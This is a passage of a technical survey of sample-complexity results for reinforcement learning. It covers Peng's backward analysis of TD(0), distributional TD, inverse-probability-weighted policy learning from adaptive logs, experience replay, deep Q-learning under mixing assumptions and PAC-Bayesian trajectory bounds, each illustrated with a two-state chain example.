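Peng's solution is to read the trajectory from the end. Choose the state whose final error is of interest, and let $w_n(s)$ be the weight that this error gives to noise in entry $s$, once one has read the last $n$ transitions. At first the chosen state has weight 1 and the others have none. Suppose the next transition back in time went from $y$ to $x$. Its noise counts with weight $\alpha w_n(y)$, which is known before one reads the transition. The weights then change to

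$$w_{n+1}=w_n+\alpha\,w_n(y)\,(\gamma e_x-e_y).$$

Each step removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight on $y$, moves a share $\gamma$ of that amount to $x$, and discards the rest. The weights are predictable in the backward record. The total weight starts at 1 and falls by $(1-\gamma)\alpha w_n(y)$ at each step, so the combined weight of all the noise in the run is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the run is.

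The difficulty is that the TD errors don't have mean zero conditional on the state the chain moves to. If the chain is now in state 1, it came from state 0 with probability 0.01, in which case the TD error was 7.55, so the expected noise from state 0 is 0.0755. If the chain is now in state 0, the expected noise from state 0 is $0.99\times(-0.076)\approx-0.0755$, which cancels the positive term only in the long run.

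We can restore the martingale by solving a Poisson equation for the backward chain. For noise from state 0, the solution $u(x)$ is the expected TD error of the first transition out of state 0 found when reading the chain backward from $x$, with $u(0)=0$. From state 1, that transition must be a switch from state 0 to state 1, so $u(1)=7.55$. Since $u$ is an expected TD error, it can't exceed the largest TD error, however slowly the chain mixes. In the share question, by contrast, $u$ grew with the length of a stay.

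Peng then applies Freedman's inequality. The weighted variances add up to at most order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, by the same accounting that saved a factor in the exploration bonuses: the discounted variances of the TD errors sum to the variance of the discounted reward. Bounding each variance separately would give $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. The noise floor becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

up to logarithms, so a step size of about $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2$ is enough. Putting this into the earlier run length $1/((1-\gamma)\alpha\mu_{\min})$ gives the third power.

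### One hitting time to forget the start

The matrix $\Phi_{T,0}$ determines how much of the initial error remains. Peng describes it by placing an imaginary particle in the chosen state and reading the trajectory backward. Each time the particle's state appears, the particle stays there with probability $1-\alpha$, moves to the state that came next in the trajectory with probability $\alpha\gamma$, and dies with probability $\alpha(1-\gamma)$. The probability that it survives the whole run is the expected weight of the initial table in the final estimate.

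The particle moves or dies about once in $1/\alpha$ visits, and one in $1/(1-\gamma)$ of these events is a death. Successive visits to a state are at most $1/\mu_{\min}$ steps apart on average, so these waits add up to $1/((1-\gamma)\alpha\mu_{\min})$. A move can also take the particle to a state that the backward reading won't reach for a long time, but Peng shows that these extra waits mostly cancel rather than adding a hitting time per move. Let $a(i)$ be the average time that the backward chain takes to reach state $i$ from a stationary start. The wait after a move from $i$ to $j$ is $a(j)-a(i)$ plus a part that return times already cover. Over many moves the differences cancel and leave a single hitting time.

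The number of samples that TD(0) needs is therefore of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+h_*,$$

up to logarithms, where $h_*$ is the largest expected hitting time between any two states of the backward chain. This holds for $\varepsilon\le1$ and any starting state. If the data come from a different policy than the one the learner evaluates, the leading term also contains the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. Peng proves the same rate for a decreasing step size, and for one that the learner sets from observed visit counts without knowing $\mu_{\min}$, $h_*$ or the mixing time.

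### The two-state example

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading term is $2\times1{,}000\times100=200{,}000$ steps. The two-state chain is reversible, so its backward and forward hitting times are both 100 steps. The table compares the bounds for this chain, ignoring constants and logarithms. The fourth-power bound is the one-action version that Peng quotes.

| Analysis, with one action | Leading term | Separate term for dependence |
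|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman | 1,400,000,000 | none |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 20,000,000 | 700 |
| Gen Li and co-authors, 2024 | 2,000,000 | 700 |
| Li and colleagues, variance reduction | 200,000 | 700 |
| Peng | 200,000 | 100 |

The figure of 200,000 happens to be realistic. A direct calculation for small steps suggests that TD(0), started from zero with a constant step size of 0.0005, brings both estimates within 0.1 of the true values after about 250,000 steps, with 95% confidence. Averaging the estimates, with suitably decreasing step sizes, would need only about 50,000 steps. The explicit constants in Peng's theorem are much more conservative, giving a step size of about $2\times10^{-9}$ and a run of $10^{12}$ steps.

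A hitting time can be short even if the chain mixes slowly or not at all. With a switch probability of 0.99, the mixing time is still 35, but $h_*$ is about 1. The strictly alternating chain never mixes and has $h_*=1$, so its bound is essentially the same 200,000 steps. Peng's practical example is a warehouse with seasonal demand. If the state includes the season, the chain is periodic, but every state still has a finite hitting time.

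For chains that mix, $h_*$ is at most of order $t_{\mathrm{mix}}/\mu_{\min}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Substituting this for $h_*$ gives a mixing-time bound that still improves on the earlier ones by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the separate term.

### A state that the chain rarely reaches

The leading term amounts to $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)=100{,}000$ visits per entry, so a rare state makes the run longer even if the chain mixes quickly. Peng studies a family of two-state chains that includes the running example and allows one state to be rare. Suppose the chain spends only 0.1% of its time in state 1:

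| Chain | Mixing time | Leading term | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, visits of 100 steps | 35 | 200,000 | 100 |
| Rare state, visits of about 50 steps | 69 | 100,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Rare state, visits of about a million steps | 1,400,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The second chain takes only twice as long to mix as the first, but the run must be 500 times longer to collect the same number of visits to the rare state. In the third chain, the hitting time (the wait for a first visit to the rare state) exceeds the leading term.

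No algorithm can avoid this wait. Suppose the third chain starts in the common state, and the learner doesn't know whether the rare state pays 0 or 1 per step, so the rare state's value could be either 0 or about 10. There is a 90% chance that the chain never visits the rare state in 100 million steps, and if it doesn't, the data are the same in both cases. Any estimate is therefore wrong by about 5 or more with probability at least 45% in one of the two cases. This holds even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities.

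The problem is this severe because the guarantee covers every entry. The root-mean-square error used for linear TD weights each state by its stationary probability, so an error of 5 in a state with probability 0.1% counts as only 0.16.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

Two states with the same value can carry different risks, because a value is an average. Distributional TD therefore estimates the probability distribution of the total discounted reward from each state. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, analyse a version that stores probabilities on a fixed grid of possible totals. After each step, the learner takes the distribution stored for the state it reached, multiplies the totals by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. It then splits the probability of each new total between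 neighbouring grid points and moves the distribution for the state it just left slightly towards the result.

They extend Peng's backward analysis from single numbers to distributions. If one measures error by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, the number of samples is again of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+h_*.$$

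Up to constants and logarithms, learning the whole distribution thus needs no more data than Peng's bound for its mean. It does need much more memory, because the theorem requires $4/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ grid intervals per state, or 400,000 in the example. The Cramér distance, the square root of the integrated squared gap between the same two functions, gives a leading term with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^3$. The smaller power doesn't make the method more efficient, because the same $\varepsilon$ sets a different requirement under each distance.

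As in Peng's theorem, the bound depends on the chain only through $\mu_{\min}$ and $h_*$, and the chain may be periodic. An earlier approach, which kept only observations spaced roughly one mixing time apart, multiplied the leading term by $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. In the two-state example, that would mean 7 million steps instead of 200,000. Kaya and Hashemi also ran simulations on a ring of five states. The long-run squared error grew in proportion to the step size but didn't increase with the dependence between samples, and poor coverage only lengthened the time needed to reach that error.

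Their lower bounds show that, for chains with given limits on $\mu_{\min}$ and $h_*$, no method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. One proof uses a chain that stays in a rewarding state for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at a time. A slight change in the probability of staying shifts the distribution of rewards by more than $2\varepsilon$, but is hard to detect from the few transitions that start in that state. The second proof puts the reward in a state that the chain takes a long time to reach, as in the rare-state example. Peng has similar lower bounds for ordinary values, but they require $1/(1-\gamma)\ge64$ and so don't cover $\gamma=0.9$.

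The constants in these lower bounds are as conservative as those in the upper bounds. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\mu_{\min}=1/8$, the leading term is 800,000 steps. At 95% confidence, the corresponding lower bound for the 1-Wasserstein distance rules out only runs shorter than 47 steps.

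## Learning from stored data

The TD and Q-learning results above mostly concern algorithms that use each transition once, as it arrives. Many learners work from stored data, either because someone else collected it or because reusing old transitions reduces the need to collect new ones. The data may be the log of an adaptive experiment, such as a news site that learns to show the headlines readers click more often. The readers arrive independently, and only the choice of headline depends on the past, so martingale arguments are enough to analyse the log. A replay buffer holds stretches of trajectory, in which each state depends on the one before, so its analysis usually requires mixing assumptions again.

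### Weighting by the probability of the action

At step $t$ of an adaptive experiment, a context $X_t$ arrives, such as a reader's browsing history. The logger picks action $W_t=w$ with probability $e_t(X_t,w)$, which may depend on everything seen so far, and records an outcome $Y_t$ with mean $\mu(X_t,W_t)$. A learner wants to use this log to estimate the value $Q(\pi)=\mathbb E[\mu(X,\pi(X))]$ of a different policy $\pi$.

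Plain averages are biased, as in the bandit examples. Inverse-probability weighting counts an outcome only if the logger happened to take the action that $\pi$ would have taken, and divides it by the probability of that action:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_t=\pi(X_t)\}}{e_t(X_t,\pi(X_t))}\,Y_t\;\Big|\;\text{past},X_t\Big]=\mu(X_t,\pi(X_t)).$$

The actions match with probability exactly $e_t$, which cancels the denominator. It doesn't matter how the logger arrived at that probability.

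For example, suppose a logger tries an action that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then tries the action again with probability 0.9 if it paid 1, and with probability 0.1 if it paid 0. The sample mean has expected value 0.4 instead of 0.5. Weighting divides the second reward $Y_2$ by the probability of the second try, 0.9 or 0.1, and counts a missing reward as zero. The weighted score has expected value 0.5 in both cases. But after a first reward of 0, the score is 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 4.75, which is 19 times that of the reward itself.

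A prediction $\hat\mu_t$ of the outcome can reduce this variance. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, use the augmented score

$$\hat\Gamma_t(\pi)=\hat\mu_t(X_t,\pi(X_t))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{W_t=\pi(X_t)\}}{e_t(X_t,\pi(X_t))}\big[Y_t-\hat\mu_t(X_t,\pi(X_t))\big].$$

In the example, predicting 0.5 lowers the variance from 4.75 to 2.5. The score has the right conditional mean even if the prediction is poor, because the weighted correction removes the prediction's error on average. The learner must fit $\hat\mu_t$ to earlier data only, so that $\hat\mu_t$ is predictable and the deviations $\hat\Gamma_t(\pi)-\mu(X_t,\pi(X_t))$ are martingale differences.

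### Confidence intervals when the variance stays random

The variance of these scores depends on the action probabilities, which may never converge in an adaptive experiment. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Saco, 2026) studies how to report the average difference between two treatments in this case.

Suppose an experiment gives the new treatment to either 50% or 10% of later patients, depending on chance early results, and the two outcomes are equally likely. With equal noise in both groups, the variance of a score is about 4 times the noise variance at 50% and 11 times at 10%. A nominal 95% interval based on the average of these two variances would contain the true value in about 99% of experiments at 50% and 89% of those at 10%. Overall coverage would be about 94%, so checking only overall coverage in a simulation would miss the problem.

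Saco instead divides by the square root of the sum of squared deviations observed in the experiment. The resulting statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, even if the variance has no fixed limit. The theorem requires treatment probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, and finite fourth moments of the outcomes. Unlike the self-normalised bounds for exploration, it gives no finite-sample guarantee. It also holds only at a sample size fixed in advance, so an experimenter who stops when the interval looks favourable can't rely on it.

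### How fast the action probabilities may shrink

A good bandit algorithm gradually stops trying actions that look bad, which leaves less and less data about them. Zhan and colleagues let $g_t$ be a lower limit on the probability of every action at step $t$, whatever the context and history. They estimate the value of each policy by a weighted average of its scores,

$$\hat Q(\pi)=\frac{\sum_th_t\,\hat\Gamma_t(\pi)}{\sum_th_t},$$

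and choose the policy in a class $\Pi$ with the highest estimate. The best weights are proportional to $g_t$, because scores with small action probabilities can have large variances. The expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy in the class, is then of order

$$\frac{\kappa(\Pi)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\le T}g_t}}$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa(\Pi)$ measures the complexity of the class. With two actions, $\kappa(\Pi)$ is at most 2.5 times the square root of the class's VC dimension, the largest number of contexts to which its policies can assign actions in every combination.

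The sum of the $g_t$ acts as an effective sample size. If $g_t=1/(2\sqrt t)$, it is only about 99 after 10,000 steps, and halving the error takes a log 16 times as long. If $g_t=1/(2t^2)$, the sum never exceeds 0.83, so the logger may try an action less than once on average, however long it runs. No method can then guarantee a regret that shrinks to zero. More generally, Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{D/\sum_tg_t}$, where $D$ equals the VC dimension when there are two actions. (The explicit constants in the upper bound are large. With two actions, it falls below the largest possible regret only once the $g_t$ sum to more than four million.)

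Learning often doesn't require knowing $g_t$. When $g_t$ falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$, equal weights give the same rate, and the bound is larger only by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. This factor is 1.15 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 2.3 for $\alpha=0.9$.

### Sequential symmetrisation

The learner chooses a policy using the same scores it uses to judge that policy, so the proof must bound the error for every policy in the class at once. The standard method for independent data is symmetrisation. The proof uses a hypothetical second, independent dataset and a fair coin toss at each position to decide whether to swap the two observations. Swapping doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the error behaves like a sum of fixed terms with random signs. Policies that choose the same actions on a fixed list of contexts are interchangeable, so there are only finitely many to compare.

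In an adaptive log, swapping the observation at step 5 would change the action probabilities at step 6 and everything after it. Rakhlin and colleagues solved this in 2015 by replacing the fixed list with a binary tree. Each level of the tree is a time step, each coin toss selects a branch, and each node contains the observation that follows that sequence of tosses. The sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\epsilon_t\,f_\pi\big(z_t(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{t-1})\big),$$

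where $\epsilon_t=\pm1$ is the toss at step $t$, $z_t$ the node reached before it, and $f_\pi$ the weighted score of policy $\pi$. For a single policy these terms are martingale differences, since the earlier tosses determine the node. For the whole class, a cover must approximate every policy along every path, and a tree with only 20 levels already has more than 500,000 paths to its last level.

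Zhan and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because the logger's actions don't affect which contexts arrive, so their proof can hold the contexts fixed. Two policies that choose the same action in context $X_t$ have the same score at every node on level $t$, so a cover based on how often policies disagree works on all paths. On a trajectory, actions change later states, so a proof can't hold the states fixed in the same way.

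The scores can also be as large as $1/g_t$, while the original theorem needs a fixed limit on their size. The proof therefore considers only logs in which the squared errors of the weighted scores add up to at most a constant times $\sum_th_t^2/g_t$, for every policy. Other logs are rare if

$$\frac{\sum_th_t^4/g_t^3}{\big(\sum_th_t^2/g_t\big)^2}\to0.$$

With weights $h_t=g_t$, this ratio is $1/\sum_tg_t$, so the condition again says that the sum must grow without limit.

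### Unknown or zero probabilities

If the log records a probability $\tilde e$ when the true one was $e$, the conditional mean of the score becomes

$$\hat\mu+\frac{e}{\tilde e}\,(\mu-\hat\mu).$$

Suppose a safety rule lowered the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.1, but the log still records 0.2. If the action's true mean is 0.5 and the prediction is 0, the scores average 0.25, and more data won't correct the error. Saco therefore requires the log to contain the probability the system used to randomise. One can check whether the logger chose the action in about 20% of the cases with a recorded probability near 0.2. This can reveal serious logging errors, but it can't prove that every probability is right.

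When the logging policy is fixed, a learner can use the data to estimate action probabilities that were not recorded. An adaptive logger may change its policy at every step, so the data may contain only one action from each policy, which is far too little to estimate it.

When an action has probability zero, its indicator in the score is always zero, so the score equals the prediction $\hat\mu_t$. For instance, the optimistic algorithm UCB-VI always takes the action with the highest estimate, so every other action has probability zero. Its log can still help estimate transition probabilities from the actions it took, but inverse weighting can't recover the outcomes of the others. Zhan and colleagues note that Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data, may also violate their condition, because its probabilities for clearly inferior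 actions can fall too fast.

### Random draws from a replay buffer

Experience replay stores recent transitions in a buffer and trains on random draws from it. Random sampling makes successive training examples look independent, but it can't add information that the buffer lacks.

Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 steps of the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01, and the chain spent 55% of them in state 1. A million random draws from the buffer would estimate state 1's share as 0.55 almost exactly, although its long-run share is 0.5. Across all the buffers the chain might have produced, the correlation between two draws is only about 0.01. But every pair of draws has this correlation, however far apart they are, so the effective sample size never exceeds 101, the same as for the original 10,000 steps.

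Shuffling changes the order in which an algorithm sees the data. This matters for methods such as SGD, which can waste data by making many similar updates in a row.

### Experience replay for autoregressive data

Bresler and colleagues prove a benefit of this kind for linear regression with inputs

$$X_{t+1}=\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,X_t+\epsilon\,G_{t+1}$$

in $d$ dimensions, where the entries of $G_{t+1}$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. The responses are linear in $X_t$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The mixing time is of order $\log(d)/\epsilon^2$.

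For small $\epsilon$, successive inputs point in almost the same direction, so once SGD has corrected its error in that direction, the next few inputs add little. Bresler and colleagues show that SGD with a constant step size needs at least order $d/\epsilon^2$ steps to remove its initial error. In this respect it does no better than an algorithm that keeps only one observation per mixing time.

Their replay algorithm cuts the trajectory into long buffers and ignores the beginning of each one, so that the remaining parts are nearly independent. It processes the buffers in order, making one update for each remaining observation, and each update uses a random draw from the current buffer. The final estimate averages the parameters reached at the end of each buffer in the second half of the run.

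A buffer of $B$ observations covers about $\epsilon B$ directions well enough for the updates to halve the error in each of them. SGD in the original order makes progress equivalent to only about $\epsilon^2B$ directions. Replay therefore removes the initial error in order $d/\epsilon$ steps. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this is $100\,d$ instead of $10{,}000\,d$, ignoring constants. The noise adds an excess risk of order

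$$\frac{\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}\,\sigma^2d}{T},$$

up to logarithms, while discarding data gives $t_{\mathrm{mix}}\,\sigma^2d/T$. Both parts of the bound thus improve by a factor of about $\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}$. Ordinary least squares on the whole record would avoid even the remaining $\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}$ in a long run, since the noise is independent, but it needs more computation per step.

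The theorem requires a buffer size $B$ of at least $1/\epsilon^7$ observations and a dimension of order $B^4$ or more. Even for $\epsilon=0.2$, these are 78,125 observations and about $4\times10^{19}$ dimensions, before constants. The paper's simulation is far outside these conditions, with $d=10$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and buffers of 10,000, yet replay still clearly beats SGD. By about 50,000 samples, replay's initial error has fallen below the error from noise. The model is also simpler than reinforcement learning because the learner's choices don't affect the inputs and the responses don't contain its earlier estimates.

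### Deep Q-learning with dependent minibatches

Deep Q-learning represents action values by a neural network. It repeatedly draws a minibatch of $n$ transitions from a replay buffer and fits the network to the targets

$$Y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_aQ_{\mathrm{old}}(s_i',a),$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a frozen earlier copy of the network. If this copy is fixed, each update is a regression problem. Theoretical analyses often treat the minibatch as independent data. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, assume instead that it is $\tau$-mixing.

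The $\tau$-mixing coefficient at lag $k$ uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how much knowledge of the past changes the distribution of the observation $k$ steps later. This distance depends on how far probability has to move, so a change between nearby states adds little to it. For example, let each new state be half the old state plus 0 or ½, decided by a coin toss. The new state's binary digits determine the old state exactly, so the total variation distance never shrinks. But the old state's effect on later values halves at every step, so the process is $\tau$-mixing at an exponential rate.

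Halgryn and colleagues assume that a fixed behaviour policy produced a stationary trajectory whose mixing coefficients decay exponentially. The coefficients of a minibatch also decay exponentially if the sampler never draws the same transition twice and keeps the draws in time order, because observations that are $k$ places apart in the minibatch are then at least $k$ steps apart in the trajectory. Sorting the draws doesn't affect the fit, since the sum of squared errors is the same in any order. The result doesn't cover the usual sampler, which draws with replacement, because a repeated transition depends completely on its copy.

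The other assumptions are stronger. The noise in the targets must be independent of the state and action, which fails even in the two-state chain, where a switch gives a large positive surprise in state 0 and a large negative one in state 1. One step of the Q-learning update must also turn every network in the class into a function with a known degree of smoothness. Finally, the data must cover the states and actions that the policies that arise during learning would reach.

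Let $s$ be the smoothness and $d$ the effective dimension of the hardest part of the target function. After enough updates, the average error in the action values of the learned policy is at most of order

$$n^{-s/(2s+2d)},$$

up to logarithms, compared with $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ for independent data. For $s=2$ and $d=4$, an error of 0.1 would take a million observations per minibatch instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

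It's doubtful that dependence really costs this much. Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but by their own calculation that size is of order $n/\log n$, which can only add logarithms. The worse exponent comes from a term

$$\frac{\log n}{n}\,(\log N)^2,$$

where $N$ is the size of a cover of the network class. Analyses of independent data have $\log N$ without the square, and the same calculation with $\log N$ gives the faster rate up to logarithms. Since the noise has mean zero given the current state and action, Ziemann and Tu's result for realizable regression also suggests that dependence need not slow the leading term, at least for many function classes.

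The theorem also assumes that each update finds the best fit to a large minibatch, whereas practical algorithms take one gradient step on a small one. It treats $Q_{\mathrm{old}}$ as fixed, although in practice earlier updates fitted it to transitions from the same buffer.

Halgryn and colleagues estimated dependence in three standard test environments by comparing how later observations were distributed after similar short histories with how they were distributed overall. For trained policies, dependence faded quickly in a grid-walking task and a lunar-landing task, but slowly in a pole-balancing task. In minibatches drawn as contiguous blocks, it faded roughly exponentially in all three. This supports the mixing assumption for those minibatches, but Halgryn and colleagues didn't test whether the error follows the slower rate.

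### PAC-Bayesian bounds for trajectories

One can also bound the value of a learned policy directly, without first bounding the error of its value function. PAC-Bayesian bounds do this for a policy drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. They replace the union bound over policies with a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\rho_0)$, which measures how much $\rho$ differs from a distribution $\rho_0$ fixed beforehand.

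Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, consider $m$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Changing the reward at step $h$ of one trajectory changes the average discounted return by at most $\gamma^{h-1}r_{\max}/m$. Putting these limits into Paulin's bound, which uses Marton couplings, they find that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected value of the random policy is no more than

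$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{m(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau_{\min}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\rho_0)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)}$$

below its estimate from the data. Here $\tau_{\min}$ is the quantity in Paulin's bound, 307 for the two-state chain. Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds required a number of samples that grew like $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, while this one grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The mixing time isn't always needed here. The analysis allows for dependence only within trajectories, so the trajectories' returns are independent if a fixed policy collects them from independent starts. For long trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality for the $m$ returns then gives the same formula with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $\tau_{\min}/(1-\gamma^2)$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is tighter whenever $\tau_{\min}$ exceeds 199. With 1,000 trajectories, rewards of at most 1, a divergence of 10 and $\delta=0.05$,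 the margin for the two-state chain is 14.3 with the mixing time and 11.6 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The proof also has a gap when the data come from a different policy. The estimate multiplies each trajectory's return by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. With two equally likely logged actions and a deterministic target policy, that ratio is either 0 or 1,024 after ten steps. Zitouni and colleagues assume that the weighted rewards stay within the original range, but this doesn't close the gap, because changing only the last action can reduce the ratio, and with it the whole weighted return, to zero. For $\gamma=0.99$ and 500 steps, the proof limits the effect of that change on the trajectory's weighted return to $0.007\,r_{\max}$. Treating each weighted return as a single bounded observation avoids this problem too.

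When rewards are nonnegative, capping large ratios can only lower the estimated value, so the bound stays valid. The experiments, however, use weights rescaled to sum to one. Zitouni and colleagues say these are conservative in the same way, but rescaling raises the weights if the target policy would rarely have produced any of the recorded trajectories.

The PB-SAC algorithm adds the bound to Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used method for continuous control. Every 20,000 steps, it collects fresh trajectories, keeps them intact instead of shuffling their transitions, and adjusts the distribution over policies to improve the guaranteed value. On four simulated robots, it performed about as well as Soft Actor-Critic, and the reported lower bounds rose during training. On a task with long-delayed rewards, it did better than both Soft Actor-Critic and an earlier PAC-Bayesian algorithm.

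The algorithm estimates the mixing time from correlations over time in the rewards and state features, and keeps the largest estimate so far. In tests on one robot with the mixing time fixed at values between 1 and 1,000, the bounds were still informative at the high end. An overestimate only widens the margin, but an underestimate can make the guarantee false. An underestimate may not be detectable from the data. For example, if the two-state chain never switches during a short run, every reward is the same and there is no correlation to measure.
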